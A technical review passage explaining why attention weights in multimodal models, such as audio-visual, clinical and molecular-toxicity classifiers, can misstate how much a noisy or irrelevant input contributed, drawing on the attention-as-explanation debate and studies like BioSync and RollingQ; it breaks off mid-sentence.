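# Misleading attention and attribution in multimodal models with noisy or irrelevant inputs

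## What does an attention weight in a multimodal model measure, and how is it read?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as an image and a question about it, a video and its soundtrack, or a brain scan and a list of clinical measurements. The model combines the information it extracts from each modality in a step called fusion. Many current models do this with attention, the core mechanism of the transformer architecture.

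Attention gives each piece of input a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. An input can get a large weight even when it is full of noise or has nothing to do with the task, yet researchers widely read the weights as percentages of importance.

An audio-visual classifier might take a two-second video clip and label what it shows, such as a dog, a violin or a vacuum cleaner. One network cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A second network does the same with short stretches of the soundtrack. These vectors are called tokens.

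### From tokens to an attention share

The classifier adds one more token, the class token, which stands for no part of the clip. It starts as a learned vector, gathers information from the other tokens, and at the end a final layer turns it into a label. The gathering works like this. The model multiplies the class token by a learned matrix to get a query, $q$. It multiplies every token $j$ by two other learned matrices to get a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. Then it computes

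$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The dot product $q \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. The exponentials and the division, together called the softmax, turn these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The number $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$, and the output $o$ is the sum of the values in those proportions.

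Suppose the clip has three image tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, and two audio tokens with scores of 1 and 0 (leaving aside the weight the class token gives itself). The softmax gives the image tokens weights of 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07, and the audio tokens 0.18 and 0.07. Summing within each modality gives attention shares of 0.75 for the image and 0.25 for the audio. People quote the image share when they write that a model "relied 75% on vision".

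The attention weight $\alpha_j$ measures how well a token's key matches a query, and so determines the proportion in which the token's value $v_j$ is mixed with the others. The weight is computed without $v_j$, but the token's effect on the output also depends on $v_j$ and on what later layers do with the mixture. Much of the long dispute over whether attention explains anything is about this difference between a token's weight and its effect.

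The weights are also relative, so if the audio share falls, the image share rises even though nothing in the image has changed. Because the weights must sum to 1, the weight has to go somewhere even when no token matches the query. Trained transformers often put it on an attention sink, a token that receives a large weight regardless of the query.

A modality's share of attention also depends on how many tokens it has. If 196 image patches and 10 audio tokens all have identical scores, the image gets 95% of the attention because it has more tokens.

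A model computes many sets of attention weights, because it has several layers and each layer runs several copies of the attention mechanism (heads) in parallel. These weights have to be combined to get one number per modality. A common method averages the heads in the last layer. Another, attention rollout, averages the heads in every layer, accounts for the residual connection (the path that carries each token past the attention step unchanged), and multiplies the layers' matrices together. These methods can give different shares for the same clip. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) call this aggregation a major issue in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a systematic review of 55 publications on explaining attention-based models. They describe several studies that published attention plots without specifying how the heads were combined.

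Architecture also affects what the share covers. The classifier above uses self-attention, so image and audio tokens sit in one list and every token can attend to every other. In cross-attention, the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from another, so the weights compare only tokens within the second modality and contain no image-versus-audio split. Both designs are common. Kibria and colleagues count 13 papers that join the modalities into one sequence at the start and 13 that use cross-attention in a single direction.

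### Why input-dependent weights should help

The simplest way to fuse is a weighted average, $z = w_a h_a + w_v h_v$, where $h_a$ and $h_v$ summarise the audio and the picture and the two weights stay fixed after training. If $w_a$ is 0.4, a soundtrack of pure static gets a weight of 0.4, just as a clean bark does. Joining the two summaries end to end and applying a linear layer does the same thing with matrices in place of the single weights. The fusion step is fixed, but the whole network's response to a bad input is not necessarily fixed, because later layers may still damp it.

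Attention computes its weights separately for each clip, so a model could shift weight from the audio to the picture if static produced keys that matched the class token's query poorly. In principle, training encourages this, because when static pushes the output away from the right label, a weaker match between the query and static-like keys would reduce the error. But the training data must include bad soundtracks, and the keys of audio tokens must differ between good and bad sound. Neither is guaranteed, and trained models can keep attending to a modality after noise has replaced it.

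Model builders often state as a design goal that attention weights should track input quality. In *Multimodal Fusion and Transfer Learning for the Detection of Degenerative Parkinsonisms*, Durand de Gevigney, Nicastro and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could "dynamically adjust its attention across modalities depending on content and availability". In *MoltiTox*, a toxicity predictor for molecules, Park and Lee (2025) preferred attention to simple concatenation because attention weights are specific to each sample. These are reasons to build a model with attention, but they don't establish that the trained weights track input quality.

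### Attribution, and three ways an input can be bad

An attribution is a score for how much an input, or a whole modality, contributed to a prediction. An input's share of attention is one candidate for this score. Gradient methods instead measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. A third candidate is the Shapley value, which is an input's average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the inputs. With only audio and picture there are two orders, so the audio's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when added after the picture.

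An attribution is faithful if the features it marks as important are the ones the model relied on. Kibria and colleagues give a similar definition. The most direct way to check faithfulness is to compare the attribution with the removal effect, which is the change in output or accuracy when one removes or replaces a modality.

Suppose the classifier receives a clip of a dog with static on the soundtrack, and the audio share is 0.6. If the label stays "dog" with the same confidence whatever replaces the static, the model ignored the audio and the attribution is unfaithful. If the label is "vacuum cleaner" and changes to "dog" when the static is removed, the noise misled the model, and the large audio share fairly describes what happened. The attention plot looks the same in both cases, but the first calls for a better explanation and the second for a better model.

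The type of bad input also matters. The static is a noisy input, meaning that some or all of its useful information has been destroyed. Clear piano music laid over the same clip is an irrelevant input, because the recording is intact but carries no information about the correct answer. When an input is missing, the model typically receives a stand-in, such as zeros or a learned placeholder vector. A signal-quality check might detect the static, but it would not flag the piano music.

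Engineers sometimes design a model to treat noisy signals as missing. In *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, El Othmani and Naouali (2026) replace a heart or skin-conductance recording with a learned "absent" vector when its signal-to-noise ratio falls below 10 decibels or artifacts fill more than 20% of the time window. On BioVid, a benchmark of video and body signals from people exposed to painful heat, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.6% when the skin-conductance sensor failed and to 73.1% when its signal was noisy. The difference between those two drops is too small to be reliable, since accuracy varies by about two points between runs. El Othmani and Naouali did not test a signal at, say, 12 decibels, which would not be replaced, so the fusion weights would have to handle the noise.

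### How published work reads the weights

Kibria and colleagues reviewed 55 publications and found that attention-based techniques were the most common form of explanation. They searched for papers on explainability and excluded studies that only ran ablations (experiments that leave a component out) without an established explanation technique, so the finding describes people who set out to explain attention models, not everyone who builds them. The review also covers how those people checked their explanations. It lists 18 papers that tested faithfulness in some form and one that tested robustness. It has 47 entries under qualitative human judgement, such as whether a heatmap looks sensible or agrees with domain knowledge, with some papers counted more than once.

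Researchers continued to read attention weights as measures of importance after January 2024, where the review's main search stopped. Wu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-modal multi-task internet sentiment recognition model*, classify short Chinese video segments as negative, neutral or positive, using the words, the voice and the face. The fusion module's attention weights, averaged over the test set, were 0.41 for text, 0.36 for the visual input and 0.23 for audio. Wu and Lin treat these weights as a ranking of the modalities by importance and say it is consistent with their ablations, in which accuracy was 65.19% with text alone, 67.54% with text and audio, and 70.14% with all three modalities.

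Attention shares agree poorly with accuracy changes when audio is compared with vision. Wu and Lin partly acknowledge this, writing that removing audio causes a "comparable accuracy drop" to removing the visual input. In their results, removing the visual input lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, and adding audio to text raises it by 2.35 points, which is no real difference given a standard deviation of 0.8 points across training runs. Yet the visual attention share is more than 1.5 times the audio share. Wu and Lin suggest that the voice carries cues that overlap less with the text. This is plausible, and if it is right, an attention share is a poor guide to what a modality adds, because it doesn't account for how much the modalities duplicate each other.

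Token counts may distort the text figure as well. The fusion module receives four vectors of equal length, one from the face, one from the voice and two from the text. If each counts as one token, even attention would give text a share of 0.50, so the reported 0.41 would be less than an even share. The module also adds the queries back to the attention output, so they can affect the prediction in a way that the weights don't measure. Wu and Lin caution that attention weights are "only an indirect indicator of importance", and they plan to follow up with SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values), a gradient method and perturbation tests.

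El Othmani and Naouali use attention weights in place of attribution methods such as SHAP. Their pain model passes one token each for the face video, the physiological signals, the context (age group, sex, ethnicity, clinical setting) and the detected facial muscle movements through 12 transformer layers. A pooling step then gives each output token a softmax weight and sums the weighted tokens. They call these pooling weights a "first-order, model-native signal" for which modality drove a prediction. They left out SHAP because exact Shapley values would take too much computation, and they say faster approximations would need validating against the attention signal. That seems backwards, since the attention signal had not been validated in a comparable way.

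The pooling weights average 60.9% visual, 25.4% physiological and 13.7% contextual, and the paper cites the way they vary with pain intensity as confirmation of robust fusion. The contextual weight is hard to reconcile with the paper's own ablation on BioVid. The face alone gives 74.6% accuracy, adding all physiological signals raises it to 78.3%, and adding context leaves it at 78.3%. Individual predictions may still have changed in ways that cancelled out, so this doesn't prove that the model ignored context, but the discrepancy needs explaining. One possible explanation is that 12 layers mix the tokens before pooling, so the vector in the "context" position may consist largely of information from the face.

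In Park and Lee's toxicity model, the ranking of inputs by attention changes with how the data is split. The model receives each molecule in four forms: a graph of its atoms and bonds, a text string in a notation called SMILES, a two-dimensional picture, and a carbon-13 NMR spectrum, which reflects the chemical surroundings of the carbon atoms. Park and Lee trained and tested the model on five splits. The text string received the most attention in three and shared first place with the picture in a fourth. In the fifth, the spectrum dominated. Park and Lee conclude that the model "adaptively balances modality contributions depending on data composition".

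Each split required training a new fusion network, so the comparison is between five models rather than five situations that one model adapted to. The differences may simply come from training runs reaching different solutions, which could be checked by repeating the training several times on the same split.

The spectrum received the most attention in one split, even though only 36% of the compounds in the dataset have a spectrum. For the rest, the model receives the same learned "missing" token. If that split resembled the full dataset, nearly two thirds of its "spectra" were placeholders. The spectrum was also the weakest modality alone, with a ROC-AUC of 0.679 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and adding it to the other three raised the score only from 0.824 to 0.831. The graph never ranked first in attention, although it scored 0.805 alone, close to the text string's 0.811. Park and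 Lee note that the model uses one set of fusion weights for all 12 toxicity tests, so they could only summarise attention by split. They list SHAP and finer ablations of the spectrum as future work.

Durand de Gevigney and colleagues tested whether attention weights differ between right and wrong predictions. Their model separates degenerative parkinsonisms, the group of brain diseases that includes Parkinson's, from other conditions. It uses a scan of dopamine transporters and scalar data (the patient's age and measurements computed from the scan). They applied attention rollout to the fusion transformer and multiplied the result by the length of each input token's vector, because those lengths differed a lot between modalities. They then calculated the image's share of attention by dividing its value by the sum of the image and scalar values. On average the scalars got more attention than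 the image, and in all three datasets the image's share was lower when the model was wrong.

They infer from this that the scans carried critical information that the scalars lacked. They add that low attention to the image could also reflect an image that is poor in quality or hard to interpret. That alternative deserves more consideration than they give it, because a blurred scan could separately cause both the low attention share and the error. The groups of errors are also small, roughly 25 to 40 cases per dataset, judging by the reported accuracies.

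Their ablations also give the inference little support. On one hospital dataset, a logistic regression on the scalars alone reached 96.0% accuracy, against 95.3% for the full model. On the public dataset the figures were 94.9% and 95.5%, with no significant difference. They report a significant advantage for models given the scan only on the smallest dataset, and even there the full model's mean accuracy (82.1%) is below that of the scalars alone (83.4%). They suggest letting clinicians turn the attention to the scan up or down and measuring how the model's performance changes. This would test whether low attention to the scan causes the mistakes or merely accompanies them.

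## Why can an input get a high attention weight and contribute little?

An attention weight does not reflect the content of the token's value or the information that reaches the output by other routes. A few constructed examples show how much an input's weight and contribution can differ. Experiments on text models and one small wearable-sensor model show that they also differ in practice.

### Weight without effect, in small numbers

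Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, not on how high the scores are. In a hypothetical clip with three tokens, all static, scaled scores of −8, −9 and −9 give weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, exactly as scores of 8, 7 and 7 would. A reader therefore can't tell from a weight of 0.58 whether the token is a strong match or the least bad of three poor ones. Unless the model has learned to put the weight on an attention sink, the weight goes to the static.

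The next step is to multiply by the value. In a constructed case, the class token gives an audio token a weight of 0.8 and an image token a weight of 0.2, and a linear final layer turns the mixture into a score for "dog". If $w$ is that layer's weight vector for "dog", the score splits into one term per token:

$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(w \cdot v_j) = 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.04 + 0.20$$

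Here $w \cdot v_j$ is the effect of a token's value on the score, 0.05 for the audio and 1.0 for the image. The audio gets 80% of the attention but supplies only a sixth of the score. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention plot doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the score. The plot would look the same if the image had lowered the score by 0.20.

One partial correction is to account for the length of the transformed value vector. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, credits this approach to Kobayashi and colleagues. It helps when one modality's vectors are much longer than another's. But a long vector can still point in a direction that doesn't affect the final layer's output.

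Even in this tiny example, "contribution" depends on how one removes the token. Replacing the audio value with zeros and leaving the weights alone lowers the score from 0.24 to 0.20. Deleting the audio token and rescaling the image's weight to 1 raises the score to 1.0. The audio added almost nothing, but it took up weight that the image would otherwise have had. (Many transformers rescale vectors after the attention step, which can undo part of this dilution.)

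The weights can also have no effect on the output. If the audio and image values both had an effect of 0.5, the score would be 0.5 whether the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, or any other pair that sums to 1. Real models can come close to this case because earlier layers pass information between tokens and can make them alike.

Token counts widen the gap between attention weight and contribution. In the earlier example of 196 image patches and 10 audio tokens, each audio token would need a scaled score about 3 points higher than each patch's (roughly the natural logarithm of 19.6) for the audio to match the image's total attention. In another constructed example, the patches show a blank wall and have a value effect of 0.01 each, while the audio tokens have an effect of 0.5 each. At equal scores, the image contributes about 0.010 and the audio about 0.024, so the audio contributes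 more than twice as much as the image with only 5% of the attention.

Information can also bypass the attention layer, through the residual connection or through a separate path that some architectures add from the inputs to the output. For example, if a model's score is the attention output plus a linear function of the audio features, the audio could have an attention weight of 0.05 and still determine the label through the linear function.

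Earlier layers may also have changed what a position contains. In another constructed example, the vector at the audio position is 30% audio and 70% picture, while the vector at the image position is all picture. A weight of 0.8 on the audio position then passes on 0.24 of audio and 0.56 of picture. Adding the 0.2 from the image position makes the mixture 76% picture, although the plot shows 80% audio. Attention rollout can track this mixing, but it leaves out the values. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, raise the same concern about cross-attention, where the modalities alter each other's representations.

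### The dispute over attention in text models

Researchers first debated these problems in text-only models. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

The models classified reviews, news and hospital discharge notes, answered questions, and predicted whether one sentence follows from another. Most used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions before the attention step, so each word's vector also carries information about the words around it.

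They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 depending on the dataset and class, and the values between attention and leave-one-out were similar. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

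When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the average rank correlation (τ) between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. This fits the idea that the weight on a word's position is a better guide to that word's influence when the encoder hasn't mixed in information from other words.

The test of alternative weights kept a trained model's token vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights, either by shuffling them at random or by searching for the most different set that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Weights centred on the word "was" also gave 0.01, and shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006.

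Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the earlier layers and asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. Their models classified questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from three websites by rating. For each document, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

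Some of the models attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight generally had more effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is probably partly because documents repeat information. If several sentences mention sport, the model can lose any one of them and still predict "sports".

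Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed. This often took more removals when they ranked the items by attention weight than when they ranked them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder that mixes tokens, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

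The small example above suggests why. When the score is linear in the weights, the gradient with respect to a weight is the value effect (0.05 or 1.0), and the gradient times the weight is the contribution (0.04 or 0.20). Attention plots leave out the value effect, which in these models was often more informative than the weight. But in models with no mixing before the attention step, the weights ranked the tokens about as well as the gradients did, or better.

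They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. They tested only the last attention layer of text classifiers and did not study the multi-headed self-attention that transformers use.

### What the reply rescued

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, in a network whose parts had learned to work together. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so a search can adjust 179 numbers to match one output, and its success is unsurprising. On this view, attention offers an explanation but not necessarily the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

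They proposed four tests of their own, on the two-class tasks:

- They trained the same model with the weights frozen at equal values. On two news datasets the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Where equal weights do as well, there is nothing for the learned weights to explain, and they dropped the news datasets from the argument.
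- They retrained each model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On short film-review sentences it stayed fairly stable. For patients without diabetes it varied so much that the alternative weights found by search looked less remarkable.
- They gave the trained weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes notes this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights.
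- They trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere, so that one set of parameters had to work for every text.

The last test partly confirms the original finding. On all four remaining datasets, it produced models with nearly the same F1 score but clearly different attention, with an average divergence above 0.4 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The differences were smaller than the text-by-text search had suggested. The simpler network also usually performed poorly when given the substitute weights, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes notes.

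Much of the original case therefore stands. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments "convincing", and they agree that models with different attention can make the same predictions. But they argue that training puts something meaningful into the attention weights.

The success with the simpler network supports this, but it is evidence of which words are useful for the task, not of how much the original model relied on each one. A weight can identify a useful word and still be an inaccurate measure of that word's contribution.

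The reply resolves the question by distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones, which only have to make sense to a person. Its results don't undermine the use of attention for plausible explanations, but they give "pause" to anyone who wants the one faithful account. A claim that a model "relied 75% on vision" is meant as a faithful explanation, so the reply gives it little support. Much of the later work tried to fix attention, for instance by guiding it during training or making it sparse. *Order in the Court* also cites a blunter response from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should care whether attention is faithful when methods built to measure importance already exist.

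### From words to modalities

In the position paper *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that the problem grows when a model has several kinds of input, because attention "reflects alignment, not causal influence". A high weight shows where the model routed information, but masking that input may not change the prediction.

In multimodal models, attention maps don't measure how much each modality contributed overall. They can highlight parts of both inputs when only one matters, and they don't show how a cue in one modality changes the processing of another.

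The paper gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. Separate explanations for the two inputs highlight regions of the lungs and words in the note, which suggests that the model combined them. But in this example, the model based its prediction on the phrase "common cold" in the note and ignored the X-ray. A doctor could then believe that the scan had confirmed the diagnosis.

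Agarwal argues that attention explains a model less well with two modalities than with one and proposes criteria for better explanations, but does not measure the difference. There is some reason to agree with the argument. Words in a sentence come from one encoder and usually take one or a few tokens each, while images and sounds come from different encoders, whose value vectors can differ in length and whose token counts can differ by a factor of twenty. Adding up the attention weights by modality compounds both differences.

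### Attention and contribution measured in the same model

*BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) measured both attention and contribution in a multimodal model. The model, also called BioSync, has 1,119 parameters and is designed to run on a wearable device and score each person for signs of cognitive decline. It takes 22 summary features from four sources: heart-rate variability, brain activity (EEG), wrist movement and speech.

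Each source becomes one token of eight numbers, so the sources don't differ in token count. A learned fusion token, which works like the class token, attends to the four source tokens in one self-attention layer with two heads. A separate linear path takes the same 22 features straight to the output, and the model adds the two results. The reported attention weights run from the fusion token to the four sources, averaged over the heads and rescaled to sum to 1.

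The design started from the hope that attention would follow sensor quality. Statistics has a rule for combining independent noisy measurements of the same thing, which is to weight each by the inverse of its noise variance:

$$\hat z = \frac{\sum_m \sigma_m^{-2}\,\hat z_m}{\sum_m \sigma_m^{-2}}$$

Here $\hat z_m$ is the estimate from source $m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ is its noise variance. If one of four otherwise equal sensors has three times the noise standard deviation of the others, the rule gives it a weight of about 0.04 and the others about 0.32 each. Attention weights that depend on the input could in principle also give noisier sources less weight.

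Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues distinguished three quantities. Attention allocation is the set of weights. Predictive contribution is the drop in the complete model's AUC when one source's features are set to their training average. Sensor reliability is the quality of the signal. They trained the model on simulated people, whose data they could vary in known ways. They usually simulated 360 people at a time and ran each scenario with eight random seeds. For each scenario, the table lists the range of the four mean weights, the sources whose removal lowered AUC the most and the least, and the rank correlation between weights and removal effects.

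| What the simulation varies | Mean attention weights | Largest drop in AUC | Smallest drop in AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One underlying severity drives every source | all 0.250 | 0.024 (heart) | 0.008 (speech) | 0.00 |
| Each source has its own partly separate cause | all 0.250 | 0.035 (brain) | 0.017 (speech) | −0.05 |
| Impairment shows in different sources in different people | 0.249 to 0.251 | 0.041 (heart) | 0.023 (brain and speech) | −0.32 |
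| Speech carries no information | all 0.250 | 0.037 (heart) | −0.002 (speech) | +0.17 |
| Relations are curved or change sign | 0.249 to 0.251 | 0.029 (movement) | 0.008 (speech) | +0.32 |
| Sources have unequal, irregular noise | all 0.250 | 0.034 (heart) | 0.001 (movement) | +0.15 |
| Noise level differs from person to person | 0.249 to 0.251 | 0.034 (movement) | 0.016 (speech) | +0.20 |
| Heart and brain signals matter in combination, 360 people | 0.246 to 0.254 | 0.074 (heart) | 0.024 (speech) | +0.40 |
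| The same, 1,440 people | 0.245 to 0.255 | 0.069 (heart) | 0.028 (speech) | +0.70 |

In the first seven scenarios, the mean weights stay between 0.249 and 0.251, while the removal effects range from −0.002 to +0.041. The average rank correlation between weight and removal effect is +0.07. Speech that carries no information still gets a quarter of the attention, and removing it does not hurt performance.

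The correlations are weak evidence because they are based on a ranking of only four modalities, and that ranking depends on differences in the third decimal place. The finding that the weights are nearly equal is more reliable.

In the last two rows, the class depends on whether the heart and brain signals have the same sign, so neither is useful alone. These rows are a partial exception because the order of the weights roughly matches the order of the removal effects. But with 1,440 people, the weights for heart data and speech were nearly equal (0.255 and 0.246), even though removing the heart data hurt performance more than twice as much as removing speech.

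A further experiment added bursts of artefacts to the recordings, like those a slipping wristband would cause. The mean weights then moved between 0.214 and 0.312, in no consistent direction. When the same bursts affected the heart and brain signals together, the correlation between a signal's corruption and its weight was between −0.08 and +0.06.

### Why the weights stayed level

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues trace this partly to how the model computes keys and values. The keys are linear in features that average zero, so extra noise is as likely to raise a token's score as to lower it, and a bad sensor's weight doesn't change on average. The values are linear in the same features but aren't normalised, so noise makes them larger. A degraded sensor can therefore keep its quarter of the attention and disturb the mixture more than a clean one would.

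The attention weights also leave out the linear branch's contribution to the output. In the first seven scenarios, the attention branch accounted for only 11% to 29% of the variance in the model's raw output, and the linear branch alone scored almost as well as the full model. The attention branch accounted for about half of the variance and noticeably raised the AUC only when the class depended on the combination of heart and brain signals.

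They also checked whether the training method had made the attention weights so even. Longer training and a different optimiser made the weights vary more from person to person, and the AUC fell from 0.874 to as low as 0.769. These changes affected the whole network and may have led it to overfit, so the lower AUC doesn't show that varied attention is harmful.

Changing the scaling of the attention scores gives stronger evidence. It raised the standard deviation of the weights across people from about 0.02 to 0.08 and left the AUC at 0.872. When noise differed between people, the same change raised the standard deviation from 0.02 to nearly 0.09 and the AUC from 0.775 to 0.776. The attention weights could vary about four times as much while the model predicted equally well, much as with the text models.

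The removal effects are also an imperfect measure of how much each source contributes. Their rank correlation with the true signal-to-noise ratio of the sources averaged only +0.37, and ranged from −0.10 to +0.85. When several sources reflect the same severity, the others can make up for a missing one, so the drop in AUC understates what it contributed. Amit and colleagues note that a drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether a modality is informative by itself or only together with another.

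In the scenario that combines heart and brain signals, removing the heart data lowers BioSync's AUC by 0.074 but does not lower that of a plain logistic regression, because the regression cannot use the combination. An input's contribution in this sense depends on the model that uses it.

### How far the result carries

BioSync is one very small model, and these comparisons come from simulated data. Its nearly equal weights are unlikely to be typical. The fusion models for sentiment, pain and toxicity had clearly unequal shares, and BioSync can't show why those shares succeed or fail as explanations. BioSync also has a single attention layer, so it doesn't do the mixing that deep transformers do, and it uses summary features, whereas most multimodal models take in images, sound or text directly.

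Some of these causes are more general than others. Any model with a path that bypasses its attention layer can use a modality that gets little weight. Noise that leaves the average score unchanged will also leave the average weight roughly unchanged in a larger network. But in many transformers, noise won't lengthen the value vectors in the same way, because each token is normalised before the keys and values are computed. A larger encoder whose training data includes bad recordings may also learn features that distinguish static from speech. BioSync has little chance to learn such features because it uses only 22 summary numbers and a linear projection.

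## Why does a trained model keep attending to a modality that has been replaced by noise?

BioSync gave its four sources nearly equal weights regardless of noise. Other models develop a strong preference for one modality and keep it even when that modality contains only noise. *RollingQ* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, ICML 2025) demonstrates this in an audio-visual classifier, traces the preference to a feedback loop during training, and proposes a way to interrupt it.

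### The noise test

The classifier sorts ten-second YouTube clips from the Kinetic-Sound dataset into 31 kinds of human action. It receives three frames of each clip and a spectrogram, which is a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. Two four-layer transformers, both pre-trained on photographs, turn the frames and the spectrogram into tokens. A single self-attention layer with a class token combines these tokens, and a linear layer predicts the action.

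This model got 67.0% of the clips right, while a model that simply joined the audio and visual features end to end got 68.0%. Ni and colleagues had expected the attention model to do better, so they looked at its weights and found that the audio received disproportionately high attention. When they replaced the audio input with Gaussian noise (random numbers that carry no information), the attention stayed mostly on the audio. According to slides by GeWu-Lab (2025), the group behind the work, this happened in almost all samples.

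They repeated the test on CREMA-D, a set of short clips of actors expressing six emotions. They also ran it on two pairings of modalities from the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSEI and on two action datasets that pair ordinary frames with optical flow (a map of how the pixels move). In each case, the favoured modality kept a disproportionate share of the attention after noise replaced it.

The one-point accuracy deficit is weaker evidence than the noise test because the results include no measure of variation between training runs, and the deficits on CREMA-D (48.8 against 49.3) and CMU-MOSEI (62.7 against 62.8) are even smaller. One attention design that passes information between modalities through a few shared tokens reached 72.2% on Kinetic-Sound. So attention brought no benefit in this simple form, but the comparison doesn't show that attention is a bad way to fuse modalities.

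### How an early lead could become a fixed preference

In a model with one fusion layer, the query is the same for every clip because it comes from the class token, which hasn't yet received any information from the input. Attention can therefore differ between clips only if the keys differ.

Ni and colleagues summarise each modality $m$ by its average key $\bar k^m$ and write the sum of its scores as

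$$\sum_{j=1}^{L^m}\frac{q\cdot k_j^m}{\sqrt d}=\frac{L^m}{\sqrt d}\,\|q\|\,\|\bar k^m\|\cos\theta^m$$

where $L^m$ is the number of tokens and $\theta^m$ is the angle between the query and the average key. They treat the token counts and the key lengths as roughly equal across the two modalities. That leaves the cosine, which is 1 when query and key point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

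At the start of training, the class token's values are random with mean zero and unrelated to the keys. The expected score is therefore zero for both modalities, so both get similar scores. This assumes that neither encoder's features are informative about the task yet. Pre-training on photographs makes that doubtful here, although it probably helps the picture more than the sound.

Next, one modality becomes useful sooner than the other. Ni and colleagues rely on the greedy learner hypothesis from *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022), which says that a multimodal network comes to rely mainly on the modality it can learn from fastest. If that is the audio, putting more weight on audio tokens reduces the error. Training then brings the query and the audio keys closer together and moves the query and the visual keys apart.

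The attention weights also affect how much each encoder learns. Suppose training makes a small change $dz_j$ to token $j$. With $W_V$ and $W_K$ for the matrices that produce values and keys, the output $o$ of the attention layer changes by

$$do=\alpha_j\left[W_V\,dz_j+(v_j-o)\,\frac{q\cdot W_K\,dz_j}{\sqrt d}\right]$$

The first term is the change in the token's value, and the second is the change in its weight. Both are multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_j$, so a token with little attention has little effect on the output, and the encoder that produced it receives only a small gradient. If audio gets 0.8 of the attention and the picture gets 0.2, and the tokens are otherwise alike, the audio encoder receives four times as much gradient through the first term. The second term is less predictable, but it shrinks when one modality dominates, because the output is then close to that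 modality's values.

This completes a feedback loop. Better audio features receive more attention, which trains the audio encoder more and improves those features further. Meanwhile, the visual encoder stays under-trained.

The loop also separates the two sets of keys. When Ni and colleagues plotted the average keys, those for noise were at the edge of the region occupied by normal audio. But they were still closer in angle to the query than the keys for intact pictures were.

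A model can keep attending to noise if it scores tokens partly by which encoder they came from. Suppose, as a constructed example, that every audio token gets 2 points for coming from the audio encoder and every image token gets 0, while useful content adds 0.5 and noise subtracts 0.5. A clean soundtrack then scores 2.5, a noisy one 1.5 and a clean picture 0.5. With equal numbers of tokens, the audio's share of attention is 0.88 when the sound is clean and 0.73 when it is noise. The noise lowers the audio's score by 1 point, which is too little to cancel its 2-point advantage.

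To check the loop, Ni and colleagues tracked the size of the gradients, the correction signals that reach each encoder. On CREMA-D and Kinetic-Sound, the audio encoder's gradient rose sharply in the middle of training, around the time attention began to concentrate on audio. Both gradients later fell, but the visual one never overtook the audio one. This timing is consistent with the loop, but it doesn't establish that attention drives the gradients, because an encoder that was learning faster for some other reason could produce the same curves.

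### Rotating the query

A more direct test is to change the attention during training and see what follows. Ni and colleagues first define a measure of the imbalance, the Attention Imbalance Rate:

$$\mathrm{AIR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\theta^a-\cos\theta^v\right]$$

This is the average difference between the audio's and the picture's cosine similarity to the query. It ranges from −2 to 2, and a positive value means the query is closer to the audio keys. It doesn't measure accuracy or input quality.

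At the end of each pass through the training data, the algorithm computes this rate on the last batch. If its absolute value exceeds a set threshold, the algorithm picks a new direction for the query, called the anchor:

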